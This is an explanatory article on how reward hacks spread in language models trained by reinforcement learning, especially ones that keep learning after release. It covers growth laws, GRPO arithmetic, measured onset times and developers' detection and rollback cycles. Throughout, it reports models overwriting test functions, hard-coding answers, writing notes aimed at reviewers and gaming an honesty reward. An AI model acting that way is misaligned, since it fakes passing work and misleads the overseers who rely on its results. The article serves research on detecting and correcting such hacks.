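# Reward Hacks in Models That Keep Learning After Release: How Fast They Spread and How Developers Could Still Correct Them

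## Batch training, learning after release, and the pause between them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, giving each attempt a score, called the reward, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. No reward matches exactly what the developers want, and sometimes a model finds behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what they intended. Researchers call such behaviour a reward hack. The flaw that makes it possible is a loophole, which can be in the task, the grader or the pipeline that turns data into rewards.

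Developers of language models mostly use reinforcement learning in separate runs, called batch training, with time to review the model before they release it or train it further. In online learning, they keep updating a released model from its live use. Batch training leaves some time between when a model is first rewarded for exploiting a loophole and when the public uses the resulting model. Online learning can remove that delay, and it is an open question how quickly a hack could then spread and how often developers would have to check the model to catch it.

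### One loophole in a batch run

In *Steering RL Training* (2025), Wong, Engels and Nanda built a loophole simple enough to follow from start to finish. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems from the practice site Leetcode. Each prompt named the function that would check the answer, run_tests(). If the model's own code defined a function with that name, the model's version replaced the real one. An answer with a run_tests() that did nothing would therefore pass, even if the rest of its code was wrong.

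The model produced 16 recorded attempts, called rollouts, at each problem. The training program scored them, and an algorithm compared the scores within each group and changed the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to favour the better-scoring answers. Each change is called an update. Before training, the model tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a safeguard, hacks outnumbered correct answers after roughly 80 to 100 updates. When the researchers tested the trained models on other problems, about 93% of answers overrode the checking function, and 79% of all answers both overrode it and failed the real tests.

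A developer who wanted to catch this hack in batch training would go through a cycle:

1. The current version of the model attempts a set of tasks.
2. The grader scores the rollouts.
3. The training program updates the weights. These first three steps repeat, often hundreds of times, and at intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights that developers can serve to users or restore later.
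4. Developers inspect the rollouts, usually with the help of a monitor (a program or model that flags suspected hacks), and notice answers that define run_tests().
5. They patch the loophole, in this case by loading the real tests after the model's code rather than before it.
6. They restore a checkpoint from before the hack took hold, which is a rollback, and resume training from there.

The cycle should include the rollback because a patch changes only the task. Without the rollback, the model would keep trying to overwrite tests, at least until further training gradually removed the habit.

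Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the same cycle. In February 2026, during reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview, staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments (the tasks together with their graders) and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. The cycle was working less well by spring, when the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Some human reviewers also dismissed flags from the automated monitors as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

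### Two pauses that online learning can remove

Suppose the same model is now a released coding assistant, and its developer rewards it when users accept its edits. In one customer's project, the model's edit replaces the project's test function. The tests pass, the user accepts the edit, and the acceptance counts as reward in the next update. The task came from a user, so the developer could not have vetted it in advance.

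Batch training has two pauses. The first comes before data changes the weights, mostly before the run starts, when developers choose and check the tasks. Once the run is underway, the weights update repeatedly without anyone reading every rollout, though staff can halt the run. The second pause comes before the new weights reach users. If the model learned a hack during the run, it stays on the developer's own machines, away from customers, until someone has evaluated it.

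Online learning can drop the pause before training or the pause before release and keep the other. A developer might screen each day's user data before training on it and then release the result automatically, which protects the weights. Or it might train directly on live data and test every new checkpoint for a week before releasing it, which protects users, though training may already have damaged the weights. A check at either point is an update gate.

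The best-documented online system is the one that Cursor, a coding-tool company, uses to train its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that goes straight from collecting users' interactions to computing new weights. Cursor then runs automated tests and, if they show no significant regression, releases the checkpoint, as often as every five hours. The published cycle therefore has no review before the update, and the review before release has shrunk to what automated tests can cover in a few hours.

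The main technical reason for the hurry is that these training methods work best on on-policy data, meaning rollouts from the same version of the model that is about to be updated. Once the weights change, earlier rollouts are stale, and Jackson and colleagues add that training on stale data raises the chance of pushing a behaviour past the point where it still helps. Delay causes this problem only if the weights change in the meantime. A developer who keeps serving the same checkpoint while people review its data still has on-policy data at the end of the review, though the model gets fewer updates per week and adapts more slowly.

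### Notes, weights and drift

An assistant can also learn without any change to its weights. Coding agents already keep lessons for later sessions in text files such as CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, counts these files as an early form of continual learning, the usual name for any learning that persists through deployment. In the research paper *Learning on the Job* (2026), feedback from deployment goes into a store outside the model, and the weights stay frozen.

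Such a file is much easier to inspect than a model's weights. If the run_tests() trick had ended up in one, it would be a line of advice to define the checking function yourself. A reviewer could search for the line, see when it was added and delete it. The weights contain no such line, so developers have to infer the hack from the model's behavior, which varies. Some of Qwen's fake test functions returned at once, others checked only a few hard-coded answers, and others printed the test values without comparing them to anything. The hack also persisted when the researchers renamed the checking function. Searching for one string would have missed much of this behavior.

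*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2026) compares repairing a model's weights to brain surgery, because nobody knows how to remove one harmful pattern reliably. Developers can instead restore an old checkpoint, but this removes everything useful the model has learnt since, along with the hack.

However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the LessWrong series, points out that text files are easy to copy, so a bad lesson can spread from one agent to another without any change to the weights. Some external memories hold neural activations, which a person cannot read directly.

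The same post distinguishes bounded from unbounded updates. Updates are unbounded if the model can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint developers tested before release, and bounded if something stops it. Whether updates are bounded is separate from whether people can read them. A small set of extra weights that the developer resets every night would be unreadable but bounded, while a notes file that grows for a year is readable but might change the agent's behaviour beyond recognition. If the bound is tight, pre-release tests are still informative about the current model, so a reviewer can concentrate on what has changed instead of starting again, as they would have to without one.

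However, limiting changes to a model's weights does not necessarily limit changes in its behaviour. Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen using only low-rank adapters, which are small added matrices that leave the original weights unchanged. The share of answers with an overwriting attempt still rose from one in 1,100 to more than nine in ten.

### Whether a deployed model should keep learning

*Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the fullest recent case for models that never stop learning. It calls a problem continual if the best agents for it never stop learning. Checkers is not continual, because researchers have solved the game and more learning cannot raise a perfect program's win rate. Most real deployments are too complex for any model to reach the best possible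 behaviour, and they also change. Software libraries, users' tastes and operators' goals shift, new situations arise, and the model's own actions alter what it will face next. The paper therefore argues that freezing a model after release wastes any reward signal that is still available.

Supporters of learning after release can cite commercial results. Online training of Cursor Tab, a code-completion model, reduced the number of suggestions it showed by 21% and raised the rate at which users accepted them by 28%. Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which has learnt online since 2021, brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a frozen model is safer by arguing that a frozen model in a changing world either degrades or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. They advise practitioners to monitor a learning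 system in production and keep a fallback policy ready.

Their position applies where a reward signal exists and can be trusted. A reward hack breaks that condition, because the signal keeps arriving but can no longer be trusted. Their examples of reliable feedback include click-through rates and acceptance rates, and a model can raise either without serving anyone better. They also see dependence on human judgement about when to update as a limitation, and would rather have the agent choose the time and direction. Letting the agent choose removes the pause in which a person might find the loophole.

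The Oxford AIGI essay notes that developers now train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it, so the evaluation describes the model that people use. It then imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its tests and learns from its users for six months. Users who push back when CodeBot refuses a request often have a legitimate purpose, so the updates gradually make it more likely to comply. The original finding about refusals goes out of date, even though nobody attacked the model or meant any harm. The LessWrong post adds that safety training and testing currently come last, after capability training, but learning in deployment would come after them.

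CodeBot is a thought experiment, but there is some evidence for the mechanism. In her 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan cites the finding that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets can degrade a model's safety training. She treats fine-tuning as a weak, present-day version of continual learning.

Taken literally, the Oxford argument applies to a system whose weights change with every conversation. Each Composer checkpoint stays fixed for some hours, so evaluators could in principle test it like any other model. But they would have to fit a serious evaluation into those hours and repeat it several times a day, and Chan considers current methods too expensive to run continually. A model may also adapt to tests that are repeated often, especially if their results leak into its reward. A fast loop does have a benefit, acknowledged in the LessWrong post: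 developers can retrain against a fault within days or hours, though only after someone has spotted it in deployment.

### How common online weight updating is

Learning after release remains the exception in late 2026. According to S&P Global, most deployed generative AI systems do not change their weights in use, and what looks like learning usually comes from material in the prompt. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* similarly reports that memories and revised instructions are already appearing in products, while a lack of trust still hinders routine weight updates.

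Cursor's two models are the clearest documented cases of learning after release among language models, and Lyft's matching system is a case of another kind of model doing so. Research prototypes are becoming more common. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that collects users' sessions, extracts lessons from them, trains those lessons into the weights and redeploys the model. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) proposes continual learning as a service for deployed agents. Neither paper shows wide commercial use.

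Beyond these cases, any claim that a leading chatbot learns from its conversations is a rumour until its developer documents it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor and that, by the company's account, its model Grok 4.5 had trained alongside Cursor. That does not establish that Grok's weights change with live use. In January, Oxford AIGI wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and that developers disclose little about how often they update deployed models. The LessWrong post considers it plausible that companies would keep their least restricted learning agents in-house, where outsiders would see least of them.

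### The race between a hack and its repair

Whether developers can correct a hack in time comes down to three durations. The detection lag runs from the first update that reinforces the hack to its discovery. Repair time runs from discovery until the developers have closed the loophole and put sound weights back into service. The correction window runs from that same first reinforcement until the hack dominates the model's behaviour. Developers are in time if

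detection lag + repair time < correction window.

Developers who miss the window may still be able to roll the model back. Doing so discards all the training done since then, and it cannot undo what the model did for users in the meantime.

A hack's growth is often measured in updates, whereas the time people take to notice and fix it is measured in hours or days. In *Steering RL Training*, 200 updates took about three hours. The hack overtook correct answers after 80 to 100 updates, or about 70 to 90 minutes, so a team that read its rollouts every morning would have been too late. At one update every five hours, the same number of updates would take about two and a half to three weeks. However, the count may not carry over to a larger model with noisier rewards, and if the hack stayed rare for most of those weeks, reviewers would have little to find until near the end.

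## Why a rare exploit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly

Training cannot reinforce a hack until the model has tried it. If the model hacks in a share p of its attempts, independently each time, then n attempts contain at least one hack with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

In *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B started with a hack rate of 0.09%, and each update used 256 rollouts. At that rate, a batch has about a 21% chance of containing at least one hack, so the first would appear after about five updates on average. The hack took 80 to 100 updates to become dominant, so most of the delay probably came after the model had found the loophole.

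A deployed model makes far more attempts. At the same rate, a million live interactions would contain about 900 hacks, if users' tasks offered the loophole as often as the Leetcode problems did. Even a hack tried once in a million attempts would have a 63% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 0.03% in a batch of 256. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns that a small beta test can miss behaviour that appears once a model handles billions of requests. Some requests are much more likely than others to produce the behaviour, and the paper's method uses the most likely ones found in testing to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many requests.

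### Growth with two options

What happens after discovery is easiest to see in an idealised model with only two options, to hack or not to hack. A single number, θ, stands in for all of the model's weights, and the probability of a hack is the logistic function of θ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)).

This makes θ the log-odds of the hack, ln(p/(1 − p)). It is about −6.9 when p is 0.1%, −4.6 at 1%, −2.2 at 10% and 0 at 50%. Suppose the hack earns D more reward than the alternative.

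1. The average reward is a constant plus Dp.
2. The plain policy gradient, the simplest method of this kind, changes θ in proportion to how much a small increase in θ would raise the average reward. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), so θ rises at a rate proportional to Dp(1 − p).
3. The change in p equals the change in θ times that same slope, so p grows at a rate proportional to

D p²(1 − p)².

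Rarity therefore slows the hack's spread in two ways. A rare hack appears in few rollouts, so it has little influence on the update, and a given change in θ also moves p less when p is close to zero. While p is small, doubling p quadruples its growth rate. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about half as long as going from 0.1% to 50%.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same law for a model that chooses between good and bad answers. In that paper, p is the share of bad answers, which training reduces. Here training rewards the hack, so the equation describes how the hack's share grows.

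They also show how the growth law depends on the algorithm. Suppose the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation within a very large group of attempts, and only the hack succeeds. The standard deviation is small when success is rare, so dividing by it makes the early updates larger, and p grows in proportion to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2). In a third case, the log-odds rise at a constant rate and p grows in proportion to p(1 − p), which is exponential growth at first. Rad and colleagues derive this law from updates that penalize moving the model's answers away from those of its current version.

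Integrating each law gives the share of the time from 0.1% to 50% that remains once the hack has reached 1% or 10%.

| Growth law | Rate proportional to | Time left at 1% | Time left at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | p²(1 − p)² | 11% | 1.3% |
| Rewards normalised within large groups | [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) | 31% | 8% |
| Log-odds rising at constant speed | p(1 − p) | 67% | 32% |

Suppose a developer's alarm sounds when 10% of rollouts contain the hack, and the whole climb takes 100 updates. The hack will then reach 50% after about one more update under the plain law, about 8 under the normalised law, and about 32 at constant speed. With one update every five hours, the developer has roughly 7 hours, 42 hours or just under a week, respectively, to diagnose and repair the fault. An alarm at 1% would allow about two days, six and a half days or two weeks.

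Early growth is also a poor guide to when a hack will take over. Under the plain law, the hack in this example takes 50 updates to double from 0.1% to 0.2% of rollouts. A developer who expected it to keep doubling every 50 updates would predict another 400 updates before it reached half of all rollouts, but it would take only 50.

Developers cannot tell from the reward alone that a hack is spreading, because the reward rises whether the model is learning the task or the hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a grader's verdicts alone cannot show whether the answers it accepted include hacks. Detecting hacks requires other information about which answers are correct.

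### How GRPO amplifies a rare success

*Steering RL Training* used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on tasks with automatic graders. The model makes G attempts, or rollouts, at each prompt. GRPO calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that rollout.

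Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts fail, with reward 0, and one succeeds by hacking, with reward 1. The average is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, or about 0.24. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, and each failure about −0.26. If eight rollouts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 1. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that omitting the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, shrinks advantages by a factor of nearly 3 in groups of eight and up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

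*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that in very large groups, a success has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p is the probability of success. This advantage grows without limit as success becomes rarer, but in a real group of G rollouts it cannot exceed √(G − 1), and most groups contain no hack. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G. If only the hack can succeed and it appears in 0.09% of rollouts, the probability is 98.6% for groups of 16.

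Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update exactly. A group with k successes pushes the weights towards its successful answers and away from its failures, with a strength of √(k(G − k))/G. For a single success, that is √(G − 1)/G. When hacks are rare, such a group turns up with probability of about Gp, so the average push per prompt is about

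p√(G − 1).

For a hack at 0.09% and groups of 16, the average push is about 0.0035. The large-group formula gives 0.030, almost nine times as much. With ordinary group sizes, GRPO therefore starts close to the plain law and approaches the normalised law only once most groups contain a hack. When Bay and Yearick's exact average for groups of 16 is used in the two-option model, about 12% of the time is left when the hack reaches 1%, and about 2% when it reaches 10%. A developer with an alarm at 10% is nearly as badly off as under the plain law.

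Training pushes a model toward an exploit most strongly when successes and failures are evenly split. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) found that when small models earned a hidden reward for using a particular word, the variance of that reward within groups peaked within two updates of when the word took over.

Hacks should take off earlier when training uses more rollouts per prompt. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) did observe this, though each update also used more rollouts in total. In the two-option model, going from 16 rollouts per prompt to 64 only about doubles each update's push toward the hack while hacks are rare, so the hack takes over after fewer updates but more total rollouts. That matters for a deployed model, whose supply of rollouts depends on its traffic. GRPO also needs several attempts at the same prompt, whereas a live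 user may supply only one.

Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and samples replacements. If only the hack can succeed, every remaining group contains at least one hack. The hack's rarity then no longer weakens the update, and its log-odds rise at a roughly constant speed. But a rarer hack requires more rollouts. If the model hacks in 0.09% of attempts, it would have to generate about 70 groups of 16 to produce one that DAPO could use.

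Some evidence points the other way. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in a model with 2 billion parameters, GRPO was much more resistant to hacking than DAPO or than RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO did about as well as GRPO. The paper attributes GRPO's resistance to normalisation diluting extreme rewards, which is consistent with the arithmetic. In a group of 16 rollouts where one hacks and the other 15 all earn the same reward, the hack gets an advantage of 3.9 whether it earns slightly more than they do or a thousand times more. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore increases the advantage of a hack that earns only a little extra reward and reduces it when the extra reward is large.

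### Competition from honest success

The two-option model lumps honest successes together with failures. In practice a grader rewards honest successes too, and they compete with the hack. Moya and colleagues divide answers into correct, hacked and rejected ones. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted answers, and let c, h and r be the directions in which the weights would have to move to make correct, hacked and rejected answers more likely. Under the plain policy gradient, q grows if

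(h − c)·(c − r) + q|h − c|² > 0.

The part that contains q, the hack bias, is never negative and grows with q, so existing hacks tend to lead to more. The other part, leakage, is positive if learning to answer correctly rather than fail also favours hacks over correct answers. If each kind of answer had its own parameter, leakage would be −1 and the hack bias 2q. Hacks would then gain on correct answers only if they already made up more than half of the accepted answers, and a hack at 0.09% would become less common relative to any honest method that succeeded more often.

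A hack can stay rare for a long time even when it gets more reward than honest work. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) has an example with three options, which *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) revisits with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the model starts out choosing the best option 5% of the time and the second-best 1% of the time, training gets close to the optimum within 100 updates. With those starting shares swapped, the second-best option takes over first, and training needs more than 7,000 updates to escape it. If the highest-reward option were a hack and the second-best were honest work, the run would look healthy for thousands of updates before the hack emerged.

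Competition also complicates the prediction about group size. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group updates the model without containing a particular rare success. Suppose 20% of answers pass, including the 0.09% that are hacks. By their formula, 96% of groups of 16 would produce an update but contain no hack. Those updates reinforce only honest answers, so the hack's probability can fall. The figure is 32% for groups of two, because many have identical rewards and produce no update, and 16% for groups of 2,048, because most include a hack. When honest success is common, a moderately larger group may therefore delay the hack.

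### Shared weights, noise and penalties on drift

Honest solutions did not displace Qwen's hack, and one plausible reason is that all prompts share the same weights. On problems the model cannot solve, there are no honest solutions to compete with the hack, so it can become more common. The shared weights may then make the model more likely to use the hack on problems it could have solved. Deng and colleagues' simulator includes this spillover between prompts.

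How far hacking on one problem carries over to others seems to depend on the model and the loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learnt to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise hacking from one problem to another. In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, every problem had the same loophole, so each successful hack reinforced the same trick.

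Rewards are also noisy, especially when they come from users. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, growth scales with J, the difference between the two options' chances of earning a reward. As long as J is positive, noise slows the favoured option's growth but doesn't change which option eventually wins. If users accept 60% of hacked edits and 50% of honest ones, J is 0.1, and under the plain law the climb takes ten times as long as it would if users accepted every hacked edit and no honest ones. Under normalised rewards, if other rollouts sometimes earn a reward, the standard deviation no longer shrinks towards zero when the hack is rare, so early growth is again proportional to p². The hack then stays rare for longer, and a smaller fraction of that time remains when the alarm sounds. Each update also uses a sample of rollouts rather than the exact average, so a rare hack may take off well before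 or after the predicted time.

Many developers also penalise drift away from a reference model, usually the version that started the run. In the two-option model, a penalty of weight β makes θ rise in proportion to

p(1 − p)[D − β(θ − θ₀)],

where θ₀ is the starting log-odds. The penalty has no effect at first. It grows as the hack spreads, and growth stops when it cancels the reward advantage. Holding a hack that began at 0.1% below 10% would take a β of about 0.21D. Mroueh derives the corresponding condition for GRPO, where the limit also depends on the standard deviation of the rewards. Penalties in practice can be far weaker, and Deng and colleagues' default weight was 0.001. A stronger one would restrain honest learning as well, since the penalty applies to any change in behaviour. In online learning, the choice of reference matters too: if the developer replaces it with the latest checkpoint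 at every release, θ₀ rises along with the hack and the limit no longer holds.

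## Laboratory measurements of how fast hacks take over

The growth laws describe the shape of a takeover but not how long it takes, which depends on the model, the tasks and the training settings. Several groups have measured this time directly, mostly by giving a small model a loophole and counting its hacks during training. They used different thresholds for a takeover, so comparing their figures takes some care.

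### The test-overwriting runs

Wong, Engels and Nanda's run_tests() environment used 992 Leetcode problems. They left out any problem that Qwen3-4B solved in all 16 attempts, and the untrained model solved about 20% of the rest. An answer earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. A successful hack therefore earned 3.5 points, the same as an honest solution, and most failures earned 0.5.

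Hacks outnumbered correct answers after 80 to 100 updates of 256 rollouts each, or about 20,500 to 25,600 rollouts. Each update covered 16 problems, so a full pass through the problems took 62 updates, and hacks overtook correct answers during the second pass.

Some of the models' answers contained correct code but overrode the tests anyway. In some runs, these answers became rarer towards the end and hacks without correct code replaced them, which suggests that the model was starting to lose the habit of solving the problem. Models trained the same way but without the loophole hacked close to 0% of the time.

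The researchers also tried a prompt that explained what the checking function did, and two loopholes in which the prompt displayed some of the tests. Hacking appeared within 200 updates each time, though the final rate was only about 21% with the more detailed prompt. These runs show that the result doesn't depend on one wording, but the researchers ran each variant only once, so the runs give little idea of how much the speed varies.

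### 325 runs on the same problems

Deng and colleagues measured that variation on a much larger scale. They recorded 325 runs with 33 training recipes, each a combination of starting model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate. The runs produced more than 19.3 million rollouts from two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. All but 20 of the runs used the run_tests() loophole. In those 20, the prompt showed a few example tests, and the model could earn full reward by hard-coding their answers.

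They defined onset as the first update at which half or more of the rollouts were hacks. For the run_tests() loophole, they also counted failed attempts and correct answers with sham tests as hacks, so their onsets are not directly comparable with the 80 to 100 updates above.

Their simulator, SimHack, predicts onset without training the model in question. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack or do neither. It stores these as log-odds, along with Δ, the amount by which training has shifted them so far. A simulated update has three steps:

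1. The program draws random outcomes for each problem in the batch, using the current probabilities.
2. It scores the outcomes and normalises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
3. It changes Δ for every problem, including those outside the batch, in proportion to AΔ + b, with some smoothing from one update to the next.

A and b depend on the outcomes in the batch. A strengthens or weakens shifts that have already happened, while b adds new ones. The program uses real runs to estimate how much a hack on one problem raises the chance of hacks on each of the others. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of likely onsets.

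Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes on the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, they also ran each recipe five times and used the median onset to predict another five runs. Those predictions were off by 23.5% on average and by 45% for one recipe. Even a developer who has already watched a hack take over five times would therefore have only a rough idea of when it will happen next.

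The averages slightly understate the error because one recipe, with a low learning rate, has an error of exactly zero under both methods. The paper sets the onset at the final update for runs that never reach the threshold, so hacking probably did not reach half in that recipe's runs. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

Some orderings of the training problems delayed hacking considerably. When models trained on easy problems first, a common practice, hacking began earlier than under many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because the hard problems are left for later, when few honest solutions remain to compete with the hack. They used the simulator to pick four orders that would delay hacking, then tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly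 before then.

This method requires a fixed set of problems to put in order and reference runs in which the model has already found the loophole. A developer training on live requests starts with neither, though it could still choose which requests to train on and when.

### How much the starting rate predicts

Deng and colleagues found that a model's hacking rate before training did not determine when hacking would take hold. In one comparison, the model that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach a hacking rate of one half. The same starting model also reached that rate at very different times under different training recipes.

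A count of early hacks can also include ordinary mistakes. With the hard-coding loophole, most programs that passed only the example tests were simply faulty. Deliberate-looking tables of memorised answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

Prime Intellect found a closer link when it held the model, task and settings fixed. It asked Llama 3.2 1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one word in each run.

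| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Updates until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

"Tuesday" had almost reached the threshold when the run ended at 100 updates, appearing in 47.7% of stories. The three lowest shares match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories. If that is how Prime Intellect measured them, the true rates could easily be half or double those in the table.

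The starting rate also leaves out how often the hack earns a reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combined the two in a measure they call exposure:

exposure = rollouts per update × share that use the hack × share of those that the grader accepts.

The researchers used language models as graders, and these sometimes accepted worthless answers to maths problems, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to produce 14 such patterns at controlled rates, then trained it against seven graders. They counted a pattern as exploited once it had gained at least 5 percentage points in two successive tests. In all 12 of the main runs where the model exploited a pattern, the first one exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The first pattern exploited was the grader's weakest point in only six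 of those runs.

The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, measured in rewarded hacks per update. By onset, the exploited patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times. No pattern in the main runs reached onset from an exposure below about 1.9.

That minimum does not hold for other setups. In the run_tests() experiment, Qwen3-4B started with at most 0.23 rewarded hacks per update, about an eighth of Lyu and colleagues' figure, and the hack still took over within 100 updates. Lyu and colleagues used a learning rate 70 times lower, which may account for some of the difference. Exposure is probably more useful for ranking the loopholes in one system than for declaring any of them safe.

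Lyu and colleagues also tested a repair. In two runs, they changed the grader to reject the pattern that had taken over before, then repeated the training from the start. Another pattern took over, and the first onset came only 10 updates later in one run and 20 in the other.

### When honest work rarely earns a reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found that a hack can fade before it takes over. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on Leetcode problems and let the models rewrite the test function, without ever prompting them to do so. Each update again used 256 rollouts. Both models went through the same three phases in all five repetitions:

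- **Failed hacking, up to about update 10.** Many rollouts rewrote the tests from the start, but the new tests still contained real checks, which the model's own code failed.
- **Retreat, from about update 10 to 25.** The attempts earned little, so the models made fewer of them and tried to solve the problems instead. They seldom succeeded.
- **Successful hacking, from about update 25.** The models went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail.

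By the end, Phi hacked in 99.9% of test answers and Llama in 78.9%. Phi's success rate on Leetcode problems, measured without access to the tests, was 1.2%, compared with 15.2% after the same training with no loophole. A developer who checked at update 20 would have seen hacking attempts declining and might have concluded that training was removing them.

Wu and Tang suspected that the hack returned because honest solutions earned so little reward. To test this, they capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner successful hacking began. When they tried easier problems, Phi kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it.

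Prime Intellect saw a similar effect when it rewarded the word "silver" alongside a set of writing rules. When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, which it almost never did, the word reached half of the responses after 38 updates. It took 77 updates when the visible reward was an average over seven rules, which the model could gradually improve. It took 47 when only the easiest rule counted, because the model already followed that rule and couldn't raise its visible reward any further.

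In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, hacks spread rapidly only on hard problems. Some patterns on the easy problems had an exposure as high as 9.4 and still did not spread. The graders accepted most answers to easy problems, so an accepted hack had a smaller advantage over the rest of its group. However, the hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

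### Cheating examples from earlier training

A model can also start reinforcement learning already primed to hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the code that checked the answer in another. The models could edit both files, so they could pass by solving the puzzle, changing it, or making the checker approve everything.

Without preparation, only two of eight models learnt to hack during reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of them (fewer than 200) had passed by cheating, although nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat. The filter could not catch these solutions because it relied on the same faulty check.

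After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. The susceptible ones then learnt to exploit the checker within 100 updates of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90% during training and more than 96% in the final test. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B, its hacking rate stayed near zero.

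With the fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 examples, three smaller models began hacking earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. However, Llama-3.1-8B never learnt the hack, and the hack rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20% with the original 1.2% share of cheats.

Online learning could create the same conditions. If a hack goes unnoticed in one round of training and the developer then measures a hacking rate close to zero, the next round may still start from a primed model. The fine-tuned Qwen models would have passed an ordinary check of their hacking rate shortly before they became almost entirely unreliable.

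### Experiments where hacking did not take over

EleutherAI had little success getting Qwen3 models to learn its 26 kinds of exploit, even though each problem contained a hint that made it possible to work out the exploit. The team trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, allowed one attempt or several, and varied the mix of exploits and the settings. It could not reach high hacking rates in any run it could afford without telling the models to look for hacks.

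The team tracked the gap between the reward from a flawed grader and the reward from a secure one. In the run it published, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of the gap came from honest programs whose bugs the flawed grader missed.

The variety of exploits is one likely reason. Each kind applied to only about 29 problems on average, and a hack that worked on one kind was of little use on the others unless the model generalised.

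EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments suggest that Qwen generalises less in this way than OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. After training on 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b could each find about 35% of 13 new kinds when asked to. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

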